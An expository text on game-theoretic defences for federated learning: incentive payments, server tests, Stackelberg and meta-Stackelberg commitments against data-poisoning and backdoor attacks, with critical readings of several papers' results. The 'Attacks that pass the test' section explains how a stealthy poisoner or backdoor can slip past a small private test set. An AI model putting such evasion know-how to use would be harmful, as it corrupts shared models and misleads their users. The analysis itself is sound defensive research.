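To deter a saboteur with payments, the server needs some way to judge whether an update is harmful, such as comparing clients with one another. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) ask each client many questions with the same possible answers, such as whether a parameter should go up or down. Two clients each gain a point when they give the same answer to the same question and lose a point when their answers to two different questions match. If clients always know the right answer and both answers are equally common, two honest clients each earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per question on average. When an honest client is paired with one that reverses every answer, each earns −0.5.

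An older rule rewarded any consistent relationship between clients' answers, so a client that reversed all of its answers kept its full reward while it damaged the model. The new rule pays such a client less, but only if most clients are honest. If 30% of clients reverse their answers, an honest client earns 0.2 per question on average and a reversing client loses 0.2. If 70% do, an honest client loses 0.2 and a reversing client earns 0.2.

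The server does not need to rely on a majority if it has reliable test data. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025) give the server a private set of 200 examples. If a client's model has an average loss below 2.5 on them, the server pays the client 10 and includes the model in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model. Training costs a client 2, so an honest client that always passes earns 8 per round.

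They simulated 100 clients with uneven data over 40 rounds. Between 30% and 50% of the clients were malicious and labelled every training image as the next class. For example, they labelled a 3 as a 4. The table gives the final accuracy on MNIST's digits and Fashion-MNIST's clothing images.

| Data and malicious share | Federated averaging | Krum | Payment and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
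| Digits, 40% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| Digits, 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| Clothing, 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Clothing, 40% | 78.6% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| Clothing, 50% | 35.4% | 0.3% | 80.7% |

With half the clients malicious, the scheme is 53.2 points more accurate than federated averaging on digits. The abstract gives this gap as 51.7 points, but that is how far federated averaging's own accuracy fell when the malicious share rose from 30% to 50%. Krum's 0.3% accuracy is far below the 10% expected from guessing, probably because Krum chose models trained on the shifted labels, and those models are wrong almost every time. Krum's guarantee does not cover a malicious share of half, so this test falls outside the conditions it was designed for.

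The accuracy is good evidence that the server's test works, but not that the payments deter attacks. Commey and colleagues prove that poisoning is unprofitable for a client whose payoff is its reward minus its cost. Such a client gains nothing from damaging the model, so it has no reason to attack even before the server offers a reward. In the simulation, the malicious clients attack in every round anyway, spending 2 each time and earning nothing if the server rejects them. Their behaviour does not depend on the reward, so the accuracy would have been the same if the server had paid nobody. It came from the server's filter, which kept poisoned models out of the average.

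The reported payments also need checking. With half the clients malicious, the total for digits is 31,200, which matches the honest clients' average payoff of 7.79 multiplied by 100 clients and 40 rounds. But only 50 clients were honest, and the server could have paid them at most 20,000.

### How large a gain the payments can deter

The missing condition is simple to derive. Suppose that the damage is worth H to the client, but only if the server accepts the corrupt update. The server accepts honest updates with probability P_h and corrupt ones with probability P_m. It pays R for an accepted update and keeps a deposit D if it rejects one. Both kinds of update cost c to produce. The client's expected payoffs are

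honest: P_h R − (1 − P_h)D − c

corrupt: P_m(R + H) − (1 − P_m)D − c

The attack pays better when

P_m H > (P_h − P_m)(R + D)

With Commey and colleagues' reward of 10, no deposit, and a test that passes every honest update and 5% of corrupt ones, a client does better by attacking if H, its gain from a corrupt update that passes, is more than 0.95 × 10/0.05 = 190. The table gives this threshold for weaker tests and for a deposit of 90.

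| Chance that a corrupt update passes | Threshold without a deposit | Threshold with a deposit of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 1,900 |
| 25% | 30 | 300 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If corrupt updates pass the server's checks as often as honest ones, no payment deters a client that gains anything from corrupting the model. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a similar limit in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. Their random checks make it unprofitable to skip training, but they warn that a client may still attack when its outside gains exceed the penalty.

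The threshold of 190 applies to a client that could otherwise earn the reward honestly. An outsider without suitable data would otherwise stay away and earn nothing. It therefore gains from an attack that costs 2 if 0.05 × (10 + H) is more than 2, so H only has to exceed 30. A larger reward lowers this threshold. If the reward is above 40, the outsider gains by submitting corrupt updates even if it doesn't care about the damage, because one in twenty gets paid. A deposit of 90 raises the outsider's threshold to 1,740.

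Robust aggregation helps by lowering H. In the five-client example, an accepted attacker could move the average anywhere but the median by only 0.1. The server can therefore use a robust rule to limit what a client gains from an attack, and payments to deter attacks that are still worthwhile.

### Attacks that pass the test

Commey and colleagues' test catches crude attacks because a model trained on shifted labels is confidently wrong and so has a very high loss. The limit of 2.5 is lenient, though. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, so a client would earn the reward for submitting a model that had learned nothing. Once training was under way, a client that sent back the current model unchanged would also pass, earning 10 with hardly any work.

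A careful saboteur would leave the model accurate on ordinary inputs and corrupt it only on the inputs the saboteur cares about. If the model failed on 1% of inputs, with a loss of 10 on each, its average loss would rise by only about 0.1. Attackers can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen pattern. A random set of 200 examples would almost certainly not contain the pattern. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

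*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) includes such stealth in its definition of a poisoner, whose update does essentially as well on public test data as an honest client's. For that client P_m is close to P_h, so a test on the same data cannot support a deterrent payment. The system supplements the accuracy test with cryptographic proofs about each update. Clients must also put up a stake, which determines their influence on the model and which they gradually lose as the system rejects their updates. In a simulated run, the faulty clients' share of the total stake fell from about a half to 15%, so any corrupt updates that still passed had less effect on the model.

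### What deposits cost honest clients

A deposit deters attackers only if the server takes it after rejecting a client's update, and the server will sometimes reject honest updates. In Commey and colleagues' results, honest clients earned between 7.56 and 7.79 per round instead of 8. If rejections account for the whole difference, the server rejected between 2% and 4% of honest updates.

Suppose the test rejects 3% of honest updates. Without a deposit, an honest client earns 9.7 − 2 = 7.7 per round on average. With a deposit of 90, it also loses 2.7 on average and earns 5. An honest client breaks even at a deposit of about 257. With that deposit, the server can deter gains of up to about 4,900 if 5% of corrupt updates pass the test, but only 250 if half of them pass and 21 if 90% do. To deter larger gains, the server has to raise the reward along with the deposit or find a better test.

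The average also hides differences between clients. A hospital whose data look unlike the server's test examples might pass only 80% of the time. Without a deposit it would earn 8 − 2 = 6 per round and stay, but with a deposit of 90 it would lose 12 per round and leave. The charges proposed by Chakarov and colleagues and by Dorner and colleagues also fall most heavily on clients like this hospital.

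The server might also reject updates on purpose. Each rejection saves it the reward of 10 and earns it the client's deposit of 90, and the clients cannot check its decision because the test examples are private. Sharing the lost deposits among the other clients would remove most of this incentive, though the server would still save the reward.

A stricter test lets fewer corrupt updates through but also rejects more honest ones, so how strict it should be depends on how attackers would respond.

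## Can the server treat the attacker as the follower?

The server can plan for an attacker's response with the same backward induction it used to set payments. It commits to a defence, such as a test or an aggregation rule, and the attacker picks its best attack against that defence. Anticipating this, the server chooses the defence that leaves it best off after the attacker responds. Unlike in the payment games, the server wants less of what the follower supplies, so it may gain by randomising part of its plan and leaving a margin for an attacker that responds a little differently than predicted.

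### A spam filter that expects a reply

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applied this idea to email before federated learning existed. An email provider commits to a spam filter, and senders, who can probe it, rewrite their messages to get past it.

In the simplest version, the filter gives each feature of a message a weight, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total score is above zero. A sender wants a low score, but changing a message costs it something, because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. If x lists the features of the original message, w lists the weights and ρ sets the cost of changes, the sender chooses the new message x′ that minimises

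w·x′ + (ρ/2) × |x′ − x|²

The solution is x′ = x − w/ρ, so the score falls by |w|²/ρ. Suppose |w|² is 4, ρ is 8 and a spam message has a score of 1. The sender can lower the score to 0.5, and the filter still blocks the message. If the provider doubles every weight, the original score rises to 2, but the sender can now lower it to 0, and the message gets through. Larger weights separate old messages more clearly, but the sender also gains more by changing the features that carry them. A provider that leads the game accounts for this before it fixes the weights.

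Brückner and Scheffer trained spam filters on 400 emails at a time and tested them on later emails from four collections, divided into 80 batches. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a standard filter (a support vector machine) in 69 batches and significantly worse in 6. Against a filter designed for a Nash equilibrium, in which provider and sender move at the same time, it won only 16 batches and lost 14. A Stackelberg filter that assumed the sender only wanted to hurt the provider won 9 batches and lost 48 against the best one. It protected against the wrong changes to emails, because spammers want to sell things.

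The senders in these collections wrote their emails years earlier, in response to other filters. The test therefore shows that the model predicts how spam drifts over time, but it does not show how senders would have responded to this filter.

### Committing to probabilities

Suppose a server defending a federated model can run only one check per round, either for backdoors or for updates that damage the model in general. The server loses 8 if either kind of attack gets through. The attacker gains 3 if a backdoor gets through, 1 if general damage does, and nothing if the server catches the attack.

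If the server always runs the same check, the attacker uses the other attack, and the server loses 8 every time. The server does better by committing to a probability for each check and drawing one at random each round. The attacker may know the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

| Chance of checking for backdoors | Attacker's gain from a backdoor | Attacker's gain from general damage | Server's loss |
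|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 2.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 or 6 |
| 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 6.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

When the server checks for backdoors with probability 0.74, the attacker still prefers a backdoor, which the server catches about three times in four. If neither side could commit, then in the only Nash equilibrium the server would check for backdoors with probability 0.75 and the attacker would choose each attack half the time, giving the server an average loss of 4. Commitment halves this loss because it lets the server steer the attacker towards the attack the server is best prepared for.

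More generally, a leader that can commit to probabilities does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can commit to its equilibrium mixture, and every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is then a best response. The leader's Nash payoff is an average over those actions, so at least one of them gives the leader that payoff or better. Commitment gives no advantage when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. If the attacker also gained 8 from each kind of successful attack, the server would do best to split its checks evenly and would lose 4 with or without commitment.

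### Ties and near-ties

At a probability of exactly 0.75, the attacker is indifferent between the backdoor, where the server loses 2, and general damage, where it loses 6. The usual definition, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent follower chooses the option that is best for the leader, which here is the backdoor. Without this assumption, there may be no best commitment. A probability of 0.749 is better for the server than 0.74, but at 0.75 the attacker may choose general damage, and the loss then jumps to 6.

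Ties between the follower's best responses rarely mattered in the payment games, because a cost that rises with the square of effort leaves the client only one best response. Brückner and Scheffer plan for the worst of the sender's best responses, but in the version above the squared cost of changes again leaves only one. The contract menu did rely on a tie, because the low-cost client was indifferent between the two contracts, and the server could break that tie by paying slightly more. An attacker has no reason to break ties in the server's favour, so the server has to break them itself by stopping short of the point where the attacker is indifferent.

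The size of the shortfall depends on how precisely the attacker responds. The attacker may misjudge the probability, or the server may misjudge what the attacker wants. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) assume that the follower considers every action whose payoff is less than δ below the best available, and picks the one that hurts the leader most. In the example, if δ is 0.2, the server should check for backdoors with probability 0.7. The attacker then gains 0.2 less from general damage than from a backdoor, which is just enough to rule out general damage, and the server loses 2.4. Each further 0.1 of δ adds 0.2 to the server's loss. Once δ reaches 1, the server splits its checks evenly and loses 4, which it can guarantee whatever the attacker does.

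Gan and colleagues prove that such protection reduces the leader's payoff only slightly if errors are small. If all payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1, planning for errors of δ reduces the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ, as long as δ is below Δ. Here Δ measures how clearly the leader can make the follower prefer any action the leader chooses. In the example, the server can make general damage more attractive than a backdoor by at most 1, which is a third of the attacker's scale. For an error of 0.2, the upper bound on the extra loss is 1.6, and the actual extra loss is 0.4.

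They also construct a game in which the ordinary commitment and the most cautious one both do worse than the robust commitment by a quarter of the full scale. But the robust commitment is hard to compute, because the running time of their exact method can double with each action available to the follower. That is manageable for two kinds of attack, but a real poisoner can choose any numbers for its update.

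### Accepting or rejecting a client

In a much smaller game, the server decides only whether to admit each client. Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2023), in *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, study two clients that learn to tell two types of radio signal apart. Each client has 1,000 examples, and an attacker may poison either, both or neither. The server admits each client with some probability. Its payoff is the trained model's accuracy minus a cost for each client it admits. The attacker's payoff falls as accuracy rises, and it also bears a cost for each client it poisons.

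Sagduyu and colleagues solve this game for a Nash equilibrium, so the server does not commit first. They report that as the costs rise, the server admits clients less often and the attacker attacks more often. In a version with more clients, the server chooses how many to admit but cannot tell poisoned clients from clean ones.

A one-client version of the game shows what commitment would add. Suppose that accuracy is 0.9 with a clean client, 0.2 with a poisoned one, and 0.5 without any client, the accuracy of guessing between two signals. Admitting the client subtracts 0.1 from the server's payoff, and poisoning it subtracts 0.14 from the attacker's. If the server admits the client with probability q, poisoning lowers accuracy by 0.7q on average, so the attacker benefits from poisoning only if q is above 0.2.

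In the Nash equilibrium, the server admits the client 20% of the time and the attacker poisons it 43% of the time. The server's payoff is 0.5, the same as if it rejected everyone. If the server instead commits to admitting the client slightly less than 20% of the time, the attacker stays away and the payoff rises to almost 0.56. The server gains little because it can only deter the attacker by rejecting a clean client four times in five. A test that recognised poisoned updates would be far more useful than admitting clients at random.

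### A defence for the whole of training

Real training lasts hundreds of rounds, and an attacker can adjust its updates as it goes. Researchers at New York University and Tulane University modelled this as a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game. "Markov" means that each round's starting state depends only on the previous state and the players' moves, and "Bayesian" means, as before, that the follower's type is unknown.

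Two papers from 2023 define the game as one between the server and a single attacker that controls all the malicious clients. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the current model and a list of which clients selected for the round are malicious. The server sees only the model, while the attacker sees both. The attacker chooses the malicious clients' updates. The server chooses how to combine all the updates and how to clean up the model afterwards, and its reward in each round is higher when the cleaned-up model has a lower loss.

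The attacker's type consists of its aim, its method and the settings of that method. The server starts with a prior probability for each type, which it could base on how often each attack has appeared. It could then look for a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, which here is the best single defence against this mix of types. Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, object that such a defence never changes, although the attacker's moves gradually reveal its type.

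Their remedy is to commit to a starting defence together with a rule for adjusting it. Let θ be the settings of the starting defence. After watching some rounds, the server moves to

θ′ = θ + η × (estimated gradient of the server's total reward)

where η is the size of the step. In a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, the server chooses θ to get the highest average reward over all types after this adjustment, and each type of attacker responds optimally to the adjusted defence. The leader in effect commits to a way of learning.

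*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further. Before real training starts, the server simulates a small federated system of ten clients. It draws ten attack types at a time, adjusts the defence to each one, and lets a simulated attacker learn by trial and error how to beat the adjusted defence. It then moves the starting defence towards the average of the adjusted versions and repeats the process 100 times. During real training, the server keeps adjusting the defence for the first 50 to 100 rounds.

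The defence controls only three numbers: a cap on the size of updates, the share of extreme values that a trimmed mean discards, and the strength of the clean-up. The method therefore only tunes known defences.

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a point at which neither side can gain much from a small change. The proof assumes that the attacker's gain is proportional to the server's loss. This fits an attacker that wants to ruin the model, but one that plants a backdoor usually wants the model to work well on ordinary inputs so that people will use it. In the formal game, the server's reward depends on the loss on clients' clean data, which a backdoor barely affects, so the server needs an additional measure to detect one. In practice, it estimates its reward partly with simulated backdoor patterns.

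The game's definition allows an attacker to mislead the server while it adjusts its defence, as a client could by overstating its cost. But the algorithm trains the simulated attacker against an adjusted defence that stays fixed during that training. The attacker never learns to influence the adjustment, so the resulting defence may be vulnerable to this kind of deception.

### Tests against simulated attackers

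Li and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated clients, and the server selected ten per round. Five clients planted backdoors, or 20 when the attackers split the pattern among themselves. For attacks that cause general damage, the main text lists ten malicious clients and the appendix lists 20. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 photographs after 500 rounds. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary images, then how often the backdoor worked. FLTrust is a robust rule that compares clients' updates with one the server computes from its own small dataset.

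| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust and clean-up | Learned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% / 10.0% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 70.5% / 10.0% |
| Backdoor | 71.4% / 100% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 71.1% / 1.4% |
| Split backdoor | 70.1% / 78.2% | 66.2% / 99.5% | 67.0% / 28.4% |
| Backdoor and general damage | 31.0% / 82.2% | 68.2% / 2.7% | 69.5% / 0.3% |
| Split backdoor and general damage | 11.2% / 18.2% | 60.3% / 84.2% | 69.3% / 21.4% |

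The learned defence does best against mixed attacks, where fixed defences can interfere with one another. But the last column comes from a simpler version of the method, trained only against attackers that never adapt, so it is not evidence for the Stackelberg part. That version was also tested on the same attacks it was trained on. The results for FLTrust with clean-up need checking too, because they are identical to four digits with no attack and with a backdoor, which two separate runs would rarely produce.

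Li and colleagues tested the Stackelberg version mainly on MNIST digits. After 250 rounds, an adaptive backdoor attack worked 21% of the time against it, compared with 90% and 99% against two fixed defences. A simple backdoor worked less than 1% of the time, compared with 43% against the better of the two fixed defences. A split backdoor worked 22.6% of the time, slightly more than the 21.5% against the same fixed defence. Under three adaptive attacks that damage the model's overall performance, the Stackelberg version's accuracy was between 86.5% and 87.2%, compared with 90.2% for plain averaging with no attackers.

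The server had not practised against two of those three attacks. One of the two was a restricted form of the attack it had practised against, with one adjustable setting instead of three, so a good result was likely. The other used a different method and is better evidence that the defence generalises. The simpler version, which had not practised against adaptive attackers, adjusted to them slowly on MNIST and failed to adjust on CIFAR-10. This result supports the Stackelberg idea more directly than the larger table does, though the tables don't report the spread across repeated runs.

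### What the server must know beforehand

The prior has to include something close to the real attack. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the defence can do against a new attack, based on how much that attack's behaviour differs from that of the simulated attacks. The difference is measured from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 if two attacks never produce the same sequence of updates. The bound then allows a gap as large as the entire possible reward, so it offers no assurance against a truly new method.

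In the experiments, when the server knew the kind of harm the attacker wanted but not the pattern that triggered the backdoor, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. Results improved when the server tried to work out the pattern from the model itself. A prior based on past frequencies also treats the attacker's type as a matter of chance, but an attacker that can choose its method would choose one the server considers unlikely.

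The simulator must also resemble the real system. Against one attack that causes general damage, the defence that Li and colleagues trained in simulation reached only 12.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the server did not adjust it during real training, while a plain trimmed mean reached 65.4%. Adjusting the defence during real training without first training it in simulation gave 37.6%. The defence works only with both steps, and the server might be safer using the trimmed mean until the adjustment takes effect.

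A good simulation needs data like the clients', which the server is not supposed to have. With 100 sample images, the Stackelberg version reached 89.5% accuracy on MNIST under attack, but with 20 images it reached only 69%, because the sample lacked two of the ten digits. To fill such gaps, Li and colleagues have the server reconstruct images from the clients' updates and then blur them. Secure aggregation would protect clients from this reconstruction, but it would also prevent any defence that examines updates one at a time.

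Finally, the server must know what the attacker wants. In the example with two checks, the server committed to checking for backdoors with probability 0.74 because it believed that a backdoor was worth 3 to the attacker. If a backdoor is worth only 2, the attacker gains 0.52 from it and 0.74 from general damage, so it switches to general damage and the server loses 5.92 instead of 2.08. The even split would have limited the loss to 4. An attacker that wrongly believes the server checks for backdoors 80% of the time would also switch, so the server may benefit from announcing its true probabilities. If the server is unsure of the attacker's aims, it should move towards the even split and accept a smaller gain from leading.

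### Paying and defending at the same time

The meta-Stackelberg game has no payments, and its honest clients take part whatever the server does. A server that also pays clients has to choose its payment and its defence together, because each affects how the other works.

Suppose an honest update is worth 10 to the server and costs the client 2 to produce. A corrupt update that the server accepts costs it 100, and hostile clients attack regardless of payment. A lenient test passes every honest update and half the corrupt ones, while a strict test passes 80% of honest updates and 5% of corrupt ones. The server pays for each update that passes, and a client that expects to break even joins. The table gives the server's average payoff per client.

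| Commitment | Honest clients | 1% of clients hostile | 10% of clients hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test, payment of 2 | Join | 7.41 | 2.10 |
| Strict test, payment of 2 | Leave | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| Strict test, payment of 2.50 | Join | 5.89 | 4.89 |

If the server tightens the test without raising the payment, honest clients expect only 1.60 for work that costs 2, so they leave and only the hostile ones remain. With the higher payment, the strict test is better than the lenient one once more than about 4% of clients are hostile. One commitment can therefore keep honest clients and defend against hostile ones, but the server needs a prior over honest clients' costs as well as over attackers.

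Commey and colleagues' scheme combines a payment with a test, but its malicious clients respond to neither. To include payments in the meta-Stackelberg method, the server could set a price along with the three numbers it already controls, and its prior could include honest types. The state would also have to record which clients are still taking part.

Honest clients also respond to one another, so the same commitment can lead to more than one equilibrium among them. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) develops a general theory, outside federated learning, of a leader that guards against whichever equilibrium the followers reach, including approximate ones. A robust server would judge Pang and colleagues' payment rule by the equilibrium in which no client works, and would change the rule before announcing it.
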